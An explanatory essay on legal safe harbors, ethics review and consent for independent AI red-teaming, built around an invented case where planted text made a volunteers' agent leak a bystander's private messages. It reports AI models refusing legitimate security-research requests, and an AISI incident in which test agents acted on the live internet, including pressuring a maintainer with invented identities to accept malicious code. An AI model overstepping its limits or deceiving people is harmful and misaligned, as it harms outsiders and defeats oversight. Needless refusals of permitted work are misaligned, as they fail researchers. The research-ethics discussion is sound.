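More than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic still mostly prefer to choose their testers or set narrow conditions for testing. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has a network of outside red teamers that it vets through applications and engages when it wants to, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. A separate programme takes applications for work on AI safety and misuse.

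Anthropic's disclosure policy is open to researchers the company hasn't selected, but it sets conditions. Researchers must test "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability to report, and do no more than they need to prove that it exists. They must not tell the public or any third party about it without giving the company notice. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. These terms are familiar for a leaked password or a broken access check, but they suit behavioural research less well. A researcher may need hundreds of conversations to show that a model flatters people, and it is hard to say how many were necessary.

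As CyberScoop describes the arrangements, neither company promises to keep a good-faith tester's account open. OpenAI's 2024 wording remains the clearest example of a leading developer extending a legal safe harbor to testing of model behaviour. There is still no clear example of a leading developer offering a general technical safe harbor.

Policies for ordinary software can be more generous. GitHub, which hosts code for developers, promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy, and it grants them a limited exemption from its site rules. Before it shares even non-identifying details of a report with another affected company, it gets that company to commit not to take legal action against the researcher. This protection would be valuable for AI flaws that transfer from one model to another. But older policies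 don't automatically cover AI models. IBM (2025), for instance, defines good-faith research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so a volunteer who finds bias in an IBM model would have to argue that bias counts.

### HackerOne's framework, clause by clause

HackerOne has tried to fill this gap with a standard text, its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026, and any company that runs a programme on its platform can adopt it.

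| The adopter promises to | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| Treat good-faith AI research as authorised and protect it from legal action by the adopter | Covers only systems the adopter owns or controls, and only research that someone reports to it while the programme is active |
| Exempt the research from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it | Applies "on a limited basis", with no mention of account suspension |
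| Refrain from suing the researcher or reporting her, even if she bypasses technical protections | Does not bind prosecutors or other companies |
| Make it known that she acted in good faith if someone else takes legal action | Applies only if she asks, and only as far as the adopter has the information |

The first promise addresses the CFAA. That law punishes unauthorised access, so a prosecutor has little basis for a case if the system's owner has authorised the test in writing. The promise about bypassing protections similarly reduces the legal risk under section 1201, at least from lawsuits by the adopter.

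The exemption from the terms comes closest to a technical safe harbor, because a company that has agreed not to apply a rule to a researcher shouldn't close her account for breaking it. But an automated filter may still close it, and the company has not promised a deadline for restoring the account or a person to hear an appeal.

HackerOne's definition of good-faith AI research is wider than the one for security research. It includes testing for a potential "unintended outcome" as well as for flaws and vulnerabilities, so testing a model for flattery or bias would seem to qualify. It also omits the word "solely", which helps a researcher who also wants, for example, to publish. She still has to design the work to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly for security or safety. Withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data, or copying a system to build a competitor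 may disqualify her.

Because the promise depends on reporting, someone who tests a system carefully and finds nothing to report seems to fall outside it. Such a researcher is unlikely to be sued, but negative results are useful, and a careful volunteer might send in a short report to be covered.

In its guidance to customers, HackerOne argues that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and should not withdraw a safe harbor once it has applied. This is a clear improvement on the "sole discretion" clauses of 2024. However, these principles are not in the text that the researcher sees as the company's promise, so she may have trouble holding an adopter to them. HackerOne also states in the guidance that adopting the safe harbor does not change a programme's scope (the systems it covers, which determine what an outsider can report for payment).

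HackerOne's launch announcement (2026) lists no adopters of its AI safe harbor. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers have to switch on the AI safe harbor separately, unlike the older safe harbor for software, which is on by default for new programmes. Adopters get a badge on their programme page, so a researcher should check a company's page before testing rather than rely on a list that may be out of date.

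HackerOne sells AI red teaming and the platform on which companies display these badges, and it suggests in its guidance that researchers may come to favour programmes that have them. It therefore benefits if a safe harbor seems necessary and easy to adopt. The text is more specific than most company policies, and HackerOne's interest isn't a reason to distrust it. But because of that interest, a researcher should look at what an adopter signs and ignore the announcement's claim that the framework removes uncertainty "on both sides". The chat service, the email provider and the other model developers involved in a test haven't signed anything.

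### When the model refuses to help

As well as testing AI systems, security researchers use AI models to examine other software or help build tests. Since 2026, many researchers have complained that the models refuse their requests.

Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* ("Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI you're not a villain"), summarises complaints that TechCrunch collected in July. A model may decline to analyse a vulnerability even when the tester has the owner's permission, and the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained that this matters because it is hard to tell whether a suspected bug is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Some teams have moved to open models they run themselves. Chris Thompson, who heads the company RemoteThreat,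 believes the restrictions are pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models.

Some researchers Antipov cites use AI only for preparatory work and find the filters a minor nuisance. Others avoid hosted models for reasons unrelated to the filters. Crowdfense, which buys and sells unpatched vulnerabilities, prefers local systems for its most sensitive work because it doesn't want to send its material outside the company. The evidence consists of a few interviews, and none of the interviewees measured how often legitimate requests fail.

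The developers have a serious case for these restrictions. Engineers use working attack code to confirm that a repair holds, but criminals can use it to attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Because both would send the model the same request, Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by checking who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give approved specialists a model that refuses less often, though plainly malicious work, such as ransomware, is still banned. At OpenAI, the level of access depends on the person's verified identity, organisation and type of work.

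I expect this to work tolerably for NCC Group and badly for a volunteer, who has no organisation to verify. Restrictions are also much easier to justify for attack code than for research into bias or flattery, where a successful test produces an embarrassing transcript but little that a criminal could use. A developer that restricts both equally loses useful criticism for almost no gain in safety.

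New laws could make developers even more cautious. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) covers ten frontier AI bills in seven US states. Four had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate large developers and none creates an offence for researchers, but none includes a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

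A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and it does not distinguish between a criminal and a tester who has the owner's permission. The California law and those modelled on it cover only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but even this could describe an automated scanner used in an authorised test. Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests.

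Ordinary testing falls far below the level of harm these laws address. The threshold in the California family of laws is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io worries that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster, and will refuse doubtful requests. It calls this an inference and notes that models refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The inference is reasonable, but the laws are too new to test it, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of developers' own fears.

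According to a later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a presidential order gave US agencies until 1 August 2026 to produce a classified method for designating "covered frontier models" by their cyber capability. Disclose.io expects the resulting threshold to determine who can use future models. Volunteer researchers could then be denied access under a standard they aren't allowed to read.

### The five volunteers

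The five volunteers in the invented case faced fairly little legal risk under hacking law for most of their experiment. They owned the agent and rented the machine it ran on, so they could authorise each other to attack it. They used three developers' models through accounts they were entitled to use. In the Copyright Office's view, placing text where a model will read it does not by itself violate section 1201.

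The chat server's administrators might have agreed to an AI agent that answers questions, but that doesn't mean they agreed to one under deliberate attack. The company that runs the chat service also has its own rules for automated accounts. If the volunteers hid the agent's purpose, they can't be confident that the permission covers what they did. Each volunteer is also subject to the law of the country where she lives, and possibly to the law of the country where the servers are. If one is American, the Justice Department's policy may reassure her, but it doesn't bind prosecutors in the other two countries.

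The volunteers' biggest legal risk comes from the three developers' terms. The planted text was meant to make the models misbehave, which a usage policy may well forbid, so the group has to check each developer's policy. If one developer has adopted HackerOne's safe harbor and its programme covers the model in question, the volunteers could report the flaw to that company with reasonable confidence. But forwarding the same report to the other two would amount to admitting in writing that they had tested those companies' models without safe harbor.

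Even the adopter might hesitate, because good-faith research has to be designed to avoid harm, and the group let an agent with a known weakness handle private messages on a public server. Deleting the post within minutes counts in their favour, but their design should have prevented the accident. None of the three developers could have given permission on behalf of the person whose messages appeared in the channel.

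The volunteers could have avoided most of these problems by working in a different order. Once they found the flaw, they could have taken the agent off the public server and repeated the test on a private one, with invented messages, before trying the other two models. They could also have first asked each developer whether the test was acceptable, as HackerOne's text advises in doubtful cases. Some companies would not have replied, but skipping this step is riskiest for the person who opened the three accounts. Only she would be banned, but the whole group would then be unable to reproduce the flaw it wants to report.

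## When does formal ethics review apply to work outside institutions?

In most of the United States, an independent researcher running a self-funded study of people has no legal duty to consult an ethics board first. The duty usually comes with federal funding and falls on the institution that receives the money. Independent researchers still encounter ethics review when a co-author's university requires it, or when a journal or conference asks about it before publishing their work.

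### Where review boards came from and what they decide

In 1972 a journalist revealed that US government doctors had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men in Alabama, who thought they were receiving treatment. Two years later Congress set up a commission on research ethics, whose Belmont Report (1979) sets out three principles. *Respect for persons* means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and giving extra protection to those less able to decide. *Beneficence* means keeping a study's risks low and its benefits high. *Justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, so that researchers don't pick people merely because they are easy to recruit.

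According to *Lesson 1*, a training course from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), these principles soon became the foundation of the first comprehensive federal regulations. Many other departments adopted the central part of those regulations, which is why people call it the Common Rule.

The current Common Rule, published in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires an institutional review board to have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution and one whose main concerns are non-scientific. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and it can stop an approved study that breaks the board's conditions or causes participants unexpected serious harm. Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected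 benefits. It must also find that the researchers will choose participants fairly, seek their consent and, where appropriate, protect their privacy.

Under the regulations, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board reviewing a test of prompt injection would therefore ask what might happen to the people in the test, but probably not whether criminals could later use the published method. Volunteers who get approval still have to decide for themselves how much to publish.

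Some research on people is exempt from most of the rule. Three of the eight exempt categories are relevant to AI testing:

- Surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour, if the records don't readily identify anyone or if disclosing the answers couldn't reasonably harm the participants. Otherwise a board must carry out a limited review of privacy.
- Brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand, such as an online game, under the same conditions. If the researchers mislead participants about the purpose, the participants must have agreed in advance to be misled.
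- Re-use of identifiable information from another source, for example if it is publicly available, or if the researcher records it without identities, never contacts the people and doesn't try to identify them again.

HHS advises institutions not to let researchers decide alone whether their own work is exempt, because they have an interest in finding that it is. Universities usually give the decision to the review board or its staff. An independent researcher has no such staff, so if she describes her work as "exempt" in a paper, readers should check who made that decision.

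### Why the duty falls on institutions

The Common Rule applies to research on people that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institution that wants HHS money for such research generally has to file a written commitment to follow the rules, called a Federalwide Assurance. This commitment also binds the institution's individual researchers. The institution must also certify that a board has approved each study that needs approval. HHS explains in its course that no comprehensive set of regulations covers studies without support from one of these departments.

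HHS's example of research outside the Common Rule is a study that a company, foundation or wealthy individual funds at a private institution. WCG, a company that sells ethics review, similarly told a customer that privately funded work falls outside the federal rules if the Food and Drug Administration doesn't regulate it, unless the organisation has chosen to follow them. Many organisations do. HHS lets US institutions extend their assurance to all their research on people, whoever pays, and others adopt the Common Rule as internal policy. A lecturer may therefore need her university's approval for an unfunded survey that someone with no institution could run without approval.

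The federal definition of an institution includes any private entity, so a volunteer group that registered as a non-profit and won a federal grant for research on people would need formal ethics review for that research.

Maryland is an exception. Since October 2002, state law has applied the federal regulations to all research on people conducted in Maryland, regardless of funding, and the Maryland Attorney General can ask a court to stop unlawful studies. FindLaw's text of *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* places the duty on "a person", which would include a volunteer working at home. The federal exemptions presumably still apply, since the statute adopts the regulations that contain them. It is less clear whether an online study counts as conducted in Maryland if the researcher lives in Ohio and some participants live in Baltimore.

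Sweden has a national law of this kind, the Ethical Review Act of 2003. It requires approval for scientific research that uses sensitive personal data, such as information about health or political opinions, or that aims to influence people physically or psychologically. Whoever runs the research has to apply, even a private individual, and starting without approval can be a crime. A Swedish volunteer who stores and studies chat logs that mention somebody's illness may therefore need permission that most American volunteers don't. She would not need it if her project didn't count as scientific research under the act, but a hobbyist might reasonably be unsure whether it does.

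### When a test of a model becomes research on people

Even researchers with no legal duty to seek ethics review need to know whether their projects involve human subjects, because co-authors and publishers will ask. A model is not a living individual, so testing jailbreaks on a chatbot and studying its replies normally involves no human subjects. The same is true of testing an agent on a private machine with a mailbox full of invented emails. A review board has no reason to look at such tests, even though they may well be research.

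People can become part of a test in several ways:

- The researcher lets other people talk to the system and analyses what they write or do. Under the Common Rule, communication between researcher and subject counts as interaction, and it probably makes little difference if she communicates through a bot that she built.
- She changes people's surroundings for the sake of the study, for example by putting a deliberately weak agent in their chat room. The rule treats manipulation of a person's environment as an intervention.
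- The system reveals a real person's private information, whether from its memory, a mailbox or its training data, and she keeps and studies it. Private information includes what people do where they can reasonably expect nobody to be watching or recording.
- She recruits people to attack the model or to judge its answers.

Researchers disagree about whether recruited workers should be treated as human subjects. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, reports that the Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes annotators, who label data or rate outputs, from human subjects. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks there is a strong case for protecting annotators as research participants, partly because of past harm to such workers. A common test is whether the data describe the model or the people. When a volunteer marks an answer as harmful, the mark is information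 about the model, but researchers who compare how older and younger volunteers mark the same answer are studying the volunteers.

### The Menlo Report's four principles

A definition based on individual subjects misses much of the harm that computer research can do. For instance, an experiment that overloads a mail server may collect no information about the people who lose their email. *The Menlo Report*, which adapted the three Belmont principles to computer security in 2012, addresses this by broadening them and adding a fourth.

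Under *respect for persons*, the researcher also has to consider people a study affects but doesn't directly involve. *Beneficence* covers harm to computer systems and data, since people depend on both. *Justice* means, among other things, that a tester shouldn't single out a group merely because its systems are easy to reach. Under the additional principle, *respect for law and public interest*, researchers should find out which laws apply to them, be open about their methods and results, and answer for the consequences. This principle matters to AI testers because a study can treat its participants well and still break a hacking law or a contract with a developer.

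Nobody enforces these principles. When the Department of Homeland Security asked for comments on the report, EPIC (2012), a US privacy organisation, objected that the principles were non-binding and gave individuals few rights. It wanted the department to follow federal privacy laws instead. This is a good argument about government research, because the Privacy Act of 1974 binds federal agencies. But the act does not bind volunteers, and for them voluntary principles are better than nothing. The department has since marked the report as archived, though security conferences still refer authors to it.

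### Review through co-authors, journals and conferences

Unaffiliated people most often come under formal review through a colleague. If one member of a group takes part as a university employee, the university has to decide whether its ethics board should review the study. A US institution with an assurance can extend it to an independent collaborator who signs an agreement to follow its rules. The group then gets a proper review, and the university gains some influence over the project. The review has to happen early, because boards generally don't approve studies that are already finished.

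Journals usually ask researchers who study people to name the board that reviewed the work or explain why there was none. Many journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which allow authors who had no formal committee available to state instead that they followed the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's code for research on people. Individual journals may be stricter, so volunteers should check before collecting data.

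Conference rules vary more. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Some interviewees complained that ethics policies differ between conferences and change from year to year. USENIX Security, one of the four, made an ethics section mandatory in 2025, which surprised many authors. The conference rejected over 20 percent of papers in that year's first submission cycle, mainly because they had no ethics section.

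For the 2026 conference, USENIX kept the ethics discussion mandatory, and papers that lacked one risked rejection without review. For the August 2027 conference, it only "strongly" encourages an ethics appendix, though reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and may reject a paper on those grounds. The organisers expect established methods to need little discussion and want to save the effort for studies with new or substantial risks. The call does not require board approval, so a volunteer can submit without it, but leaving out the appendix would be unwise if the test involved strangers.

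The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has had a research ethics committee since 2022. In recent years its organisers have asked researchers who submit studies on people to disclose whether each author's institutional board approved the research or waived review, and to explain how they protected anyone the study might affect. An author without an institution can only state that she had no board and rely on her explanation. The Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference in February 2027 expects all authors to give clear evidence that they met the relevant ethical standards. Its rules, *Ethics and Etiquette*, borrow from IEEE's.

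The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, allows authors with no formal review process to use an equivalent informal one, such as review by their peers. Authors also fill in a checklist about the risks to participants and about approval from a review board or its equivalent.

All these rules apply at the end of a project, after the test has been run. A conference can refuse a paper, but it has no power over volunteers who post their findings on a blog.

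AI conferences have also published many papers that collected data from people without mentioning ethics review. McKee used a language model to annotate every paper from NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and from AAAI, another large AI conference, from 2021 to 2023. About 9 percent of the papers collected original data from people. Of these, 25.8 percent reported independent ethics review, 17.5 percent reported consent and 24.6 percent reported paying participants. Reports of review were much more common at NeurIPS (53.6 percent) than at AAAI (9.9 percent). The language model may have made mistakes, and some authors may have obtained approval without mentioning it. The papers are three to five years old, so the figures may not describe current practice.

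### Yan's study without a board

Yan, working without any institution, ran an experiment on people for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The experiment compared three ways of controlling an AI agent. Some participants approved every action themselves, some approved only the actions that a model referred to them, and some set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

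On 4 and 5 August 2026, Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry through UserTesting, a commercial service, and paid them $10 each for about 11 minutes. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan analysed 113 of the 121 complete submissions. Participants who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the seven unwanted actions than those who decided on each action individually. Most of their rules required the agent to ask first, and they usually said yes when it did.

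The participants were human subjects, since Yan was studying their decisions. Yan explains in the ethics statement that the study had no institutional or employer sponsor and that the research environment provided no access to an institutional ethics board. The study therefore "received no formal ethics review or exemption determination". According to Yan, participants gave informed consent and could leave by closing the page. The simulation didn't touch any real accounts, Yan recorded no names or contact details, and the released records leave out administrative identifiers.

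A board might well have found the study exempt, as a brief and harmless experiment on consenting adults, but the consent screen raises a doubt. Yan says the screen described the study as being about collaboration with an AI assistant, and doesn't mention any warning that the assistant would overstep its instructions. A board would have had to decide whether this was a fair summary or a deception that participants needed to agree to beforehand. It was probably a fair summary, since a fuller one might have changed the behaviour Yan wanted to measure. But a board would have judged this without Yan's interest in the answer.

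The statement is a good model for other independent researchers because it doesn't claim more ethics review than the study had. Yan could have called the study exempt, and few readers would have objected. The paper doesn't discuss whether Yan considered a commercial review board, which doesn't require researchers to be affiliated with a university.

### The options for an independent researcher

An independent researcher can get a plan reviewed in four main ways. The costs and times in the table are rough, because boards set their own fees and difficult studies take longer to review.

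| Option | Cost | Time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-charging board | Often several hundred dollars for a simple study and several thousand for a full review | Days to a few weeks | An outside board judged the plan by recognised criteria before the study began |
| Affiliated partner | Usually no fee | Weeks to months, plus the time it takes to find a partner | A board judged the plan, and an institution answers for the study |
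| Informal panel | Little or nothing | One or two weeks | Named outsiders read the plan and gave their reasons |
| Documented self-review | Nothing | A day or two | The group thought about the risks, and wrote down when |

Fee-charging boards do much of their work for companies that test drugs and medical devices. Their members know the regulations well but may need a plain explanation of what an AI agent can do with access to a mailbox. They may also ask who will supervise the researchers and handle complaints, which an informal group should have decided anyway. Conferences and journals are likely to accept these boards' approval.

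A partner affiliated with a university provides the strongest assurance, because the university can investigate complaints and discipline its staff. But the group loses independence. The study is no longer strictly community-run once a university is responsible for it, and the partner may want to change the design or lead the paper.

The quality of an informal panel's review depends on its members, and volunteers will be tempted to ask their friends. They can copy several features of a real board at no cost. At least one member should come from outside the technical community, nobody on the panel should expect to be an author, and the panel should give its reasons in writing. The group should also agree beforehand to stop if the panel tells it to. A small panel is not far from official practice, since the Common Rule allows a single experienced board member to approve certain kinds of minimal-risk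 research, though only the full board can refuse a study.

For self-review, *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) is a practical place to start. A research group wrote it to improve its own work. The guide concentrates on the first step, identifying everyone a study could affect, and includes worked examples based on papers from the group's lab. USENIX also recommends its 2026 ethics guidelines to authors who want sample ethics sections and methods of analysis.

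Self-review is weak because the same people propose and approve the study, but they can at least prove that they reviewed it before it began. Yan registered an analysis plan on OSF, a public research registry, before collecting the main data. Volunteers can register a risk assessment in the same way to show that they didn't write it after an accident.

Self-review is enough for a test on a private machine with invented data. A study like Yan's, with consenting adults and no real accounts, should get at least an informal panel review. If strangers may talk to the system without knowing about the study, the researcher should seek review from a formal board or change the design.

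### The five volunteers and their missing board

The five volunteers in the invented case have no federal funding, so the Common Rule doesn't bind them directly, but local law might if one of them lives in Maryland or Sweden. The two with university posts regard the project as a hobby, and their universities may agree. The case for calling it a hobby is much weaker if they use university machines or put the university's name on the paper. The two could each have settled the question by emailing their university's ethics office before the agent went online.

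The project was a software test while the volunteers were attacking their own agent, and the group would probably describe all of it that way. But they then let the agent talk to members of a public chat server for two weeks and kept the logs. If they analyse what those members wrote, the members are human subjects. The bystander is the clearest case, because her messages are private and can presumably be traced to her, and the volunteers want to use them as evidence.

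None of the three exemptions fits her case well. She didn't agree to an experiment beforehand, and private messages to a bot aren't public behaviour. The volunteers collected the messages through their own test, so they aren't re-using information from another source. They also can't call the messages publicly available when only their agent's mistake made them public.

A board can no longer approve the experiment, but it could still advise the group on what to do with the logs. If the volunteers had planned from the start to compare the three developers' models on a private server, a written self-review would have been enough for that part. For the public server, they could have shared the cost of a commercial board, at perhaps a few hundred dollars each, or asked a panel that included an ordinary user of the server. Board review might have taken longer than the two-week experiment, so they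 had good reason to apply early, but the delay would not have justified skipping review.

If the volunteers publish now, they can follow the form of Yan's statement, but theirs will be harder to write because they have to report that no board reviewed the study and that their agent exposed the private messages of someone who had never agreed to take part.

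## Whose consent does a study of an AI system need?

A test of an AI system can affect at least five groups: the testers, people who encounter an AI agent without knowing about the study, people whose data the system reveals, people who run other systems it interacts with, and online communities whose posts researchers collect. Testers can usually give consent before they start. Asking the others is harder, and sometimes researchers don't know whom to ask until the harm has happened.

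### What counts as valid consent

The Common Rule's consent provisions appear in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2019). Researchers must obtain consent before they involve someone in a study, give her a real chance to think about it, use language she understands, and avoid putting pressure on her. They can't ask her to sign away any legal rights. They must tell her:

- that the study is research, what it is for, what will happen and how long her part will take
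- any foreseeable risks or discomforts, and any benefits to her or others
- any alternative that might suit her better (mainly relevant to medical treatment)
- how far the researchers will keep records that identify her confidential
- whether she can get compensation or treatment for an injury, if the study involves more than minimal risk
- whom to contact with questions or after an injury
- that taking part is voluntary, and that she can refuse or stop without penalty
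- whether the researchers might reuse or share her information, without identifiers, in later studies.

Depending on the study, researchers may also have to tell a participant other details, such as what happens if she withdraws. McKee recommends that consent forms explain at what point researchers can no longer find and remove someone's data. This matters a great deal for a group that plans to publish its logs online.

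A review board can waive consent, but only if it finds and documents that the study meets all the applicable conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the level people face in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it without the identifiers.
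4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give people more information afterwards.

A study that puts a deliberately weak agent on a public chat server would probably fail the first two conditions. The agent might expose somebody's private messages, and the researchers could look for the same flaw on a private server with invented messages. Volunteers whose work the Common Rule doesn't cover don't need a waiver, but they can't grant themselves one, so if they skipped consent, they shouldn't write in their paper that they "waived" it.

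### Testers

Testers know they are taking part, so researchers rarely have a good excuse for not asking for their consent. The main risk to testers is psychological, because finding out what a model will generate about a group of people requires someone to prompt it and read the output.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. The team, led from KAIST, a South Korean university, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on as less able. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about their group. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. They filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task.

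Distress and negative emotions rose, both with effect sizes of about 1, which psychologists consider large. Participants also became more conscious of stigma, and their esteem for their own group fell, though this only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. These included shame, a pounding heart, and accepting the chatbot's insults. One participant said that when the AI spoke, it felt as if the whole world were speaking to her.

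Yet 14 of the 20 thought the task was too short, and most said they would take part again. Many were proud to have found something outsiders would have missed.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking the model from that of reading offensive text. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. With only 20 people, they could have missed a modest fall in individual self-esteem. The results may understate the risk for ordinary volunteers, because the researchers excluded the applicants who seemed most vulnerable.

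That screening was one of several safeguards the researchers set up with a counselling psychologist. The recruitment notice warned about offensive content. Seven applicants showed signs of trauma on a questionnaire, and the researchers gave them information about counselling instead of a place in the study. At the start of each session, the researchers explained the consent form aloud and asked participants to confirm their agreement. Anyone could stop and still receive the full $38, and one participant ended the task ten minutes early. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress. Afterwards there was a break with a breathing exercise, which the paper describes as optional in one place and mandatory in another. The researchers then debriefed participants and gave them a week's access to free counselling contacts. No participant reported lasting distress, but Kim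 and colleagues didn't test which of these measures helped.

Public events mostly offer testers a challenge, the company of others and perhaps a prize. Organisers could hardly assign a trained observer to every tester at an event as large as the one at DEF CON in 2023. Testers can leave whenever they like, but a prize for success gives them a reason to carry on when they are upset. McKee warns against payments high enough to tempt people into risky studies, and specifically mentions work on bias and toxic language. The choice of target can also protect testers. HackAPrompt's target was a fixed phrase, so entrants had little reason to read abuse. On a jailbreaking forum, nobody is responsible for the members' welfare.

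A volunteer group can copy much of the KAIST procedure for free. It can describe the likely content in its invitation, limit the length of sessions, have testers work in pairs and set aside time to talk afterwards. Kim and colleagues also suggest treating a model's safe answers as achievements, so that testers can succeed without the model insulting them. Trauma screening is riskier to copy, because untrained organisers would collect strangers' health information and might misread it. A clear warning that lets people rule themselves out is probably safer.

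### People who meet an agent without knowing about the study

People who chat with an agent may tell it a secret, follow its bad advice or become attached to it. If they don't know about the study, they can't take the extra care they might take with a system under attack.

Even people who know they are talking to an AI may misunderstand what it does with their messages. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026), Borges describes building an agent called Liv and adding it to his own WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months. One friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Nobody had explained to her that the photo was now in a memory store that one member of the group owned and she could not inspect.

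Borges and Gill conclude that consenting to an agent's presence is different from consenting to let it process messages. Their evidence comes from the builder's experience and interviews with twelve people in his groups, so it can't show how common the misunderstanding is. But the distinction is sound, and a security study also raises the question of whether people agree to be part of research. The notice in the invented case covered the agent's presence at most.

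In a private group of ten friends, a researcher can ask everyone for consent. If she can't ask everyone, as on a public server with several hundred members who come and go, she can put the agent in a separate channel, admit only people who have read a notice and agreed, and prevent the agent from reading anything else. A notice pinned in the main channel is much weaker evidence of consent, since many members won't read it and their silence doesn't mean they agree.

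Most security tests study how the agent behaves, so recruited testers can play the unsuspecting strangers and send it invented secrets. Some researchers will object that people behave differently when they know about a study, but this is a serious problem mainly for research on how people behave.

If a study must mislead people, the researchers should correct any false impressions afterwards. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) obtained participants' consent and warned them that some information might be inaccurate. Before leaving, everyone who had been deliberately exposed to potentially false claims went through a corrective debriefing. This was possible because the researchers knew who had taken part. On a public server, someone can read an agent's false statement and leave without the researchers knowing.

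### People whose data the system reveals

An agent can reveal private information about people who have never used it. A mailbox it can read contains messages from the owner's friends and colleagues, and its model may have learned personal details from training data. The harm ranges from embarrassment to fraud and can grow each time someone forwards a log containing the information.

Researchers can't get consent from these people beforehand because they don't know whose data will appear. Asking afterwards is practical if the system has exposed one person who is easy to reach, but not if it has exposed thousands of strangers. Trying to identify them all might be more intrusive than the original leak.

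The best protection is to give the system no real data to reveal. If an agent gives a stranger an invented bank account number, the researchers have shown the flaw as well as they would have with a real one. But a researcher testing whether a commercial model repeats real people's details from its training data can't replace that data. She can still stop after a few examples and avoid keeping the details.

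*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing messages tailored to their recipients, also involved third parties, because information from participants could include the names of coworkers, who were not taking part. The researchers treated the names as personal information that needed extra protection. They showed participants the simulated messages inside a survey and sent no emails. They removed identifiers and workplace details from the public release and kept the identifiable originals in restricted university storage. Volunteers don't have a university's storage, but they can encrypt the originals, limit access to one or two people and set a date for deletion.

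Removing names often isn't enough to prevent identification. Other members of a chat server may recognise a family story, and anyone can search for the exact wording of a post. Researchers can usually replace the message with a short description, or reproduce the flaw with invented text. To repair an agent, a developer has to know how it chose the wrong channel, but rarely what the message said.

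### Maintainers and operators of other systems

An agent with internet access can reach people the researchers never considered part of the study. This happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks in 122 agent runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

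AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure what the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't seen a clear need to. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the intended scope. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on the 28th. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour. It notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others afterwards.

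AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. That is reasonable as a description of the damage to software, but the maintainer still had to deal with a fraudulent contribution from an experiment nobody had mentioned. The 19 actions are also weak evidence of how often agents behave like this, because most came from one agent's sustained effort under unusual conditions. Even so, the incident shows that an institution with its own security team can involve outsiders by accident. Volunteers have less protection against this, and isolating the machine doesn't prevent it if the agent can still send email, as it could in *Agents of Chaos*.

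Researchers can't ask for consent from people they don't expect an agent to reach, but they can limit the sites it may contact, send its outgoing email to test mailboxes, and have it work on a copy of a software project instead of the live one. Someone should also watch the agent while it runs and be able to stop it. AISI has drawn similar conclusions and will now require staff to justify internet access in each case. It is also introducing live monitoring.

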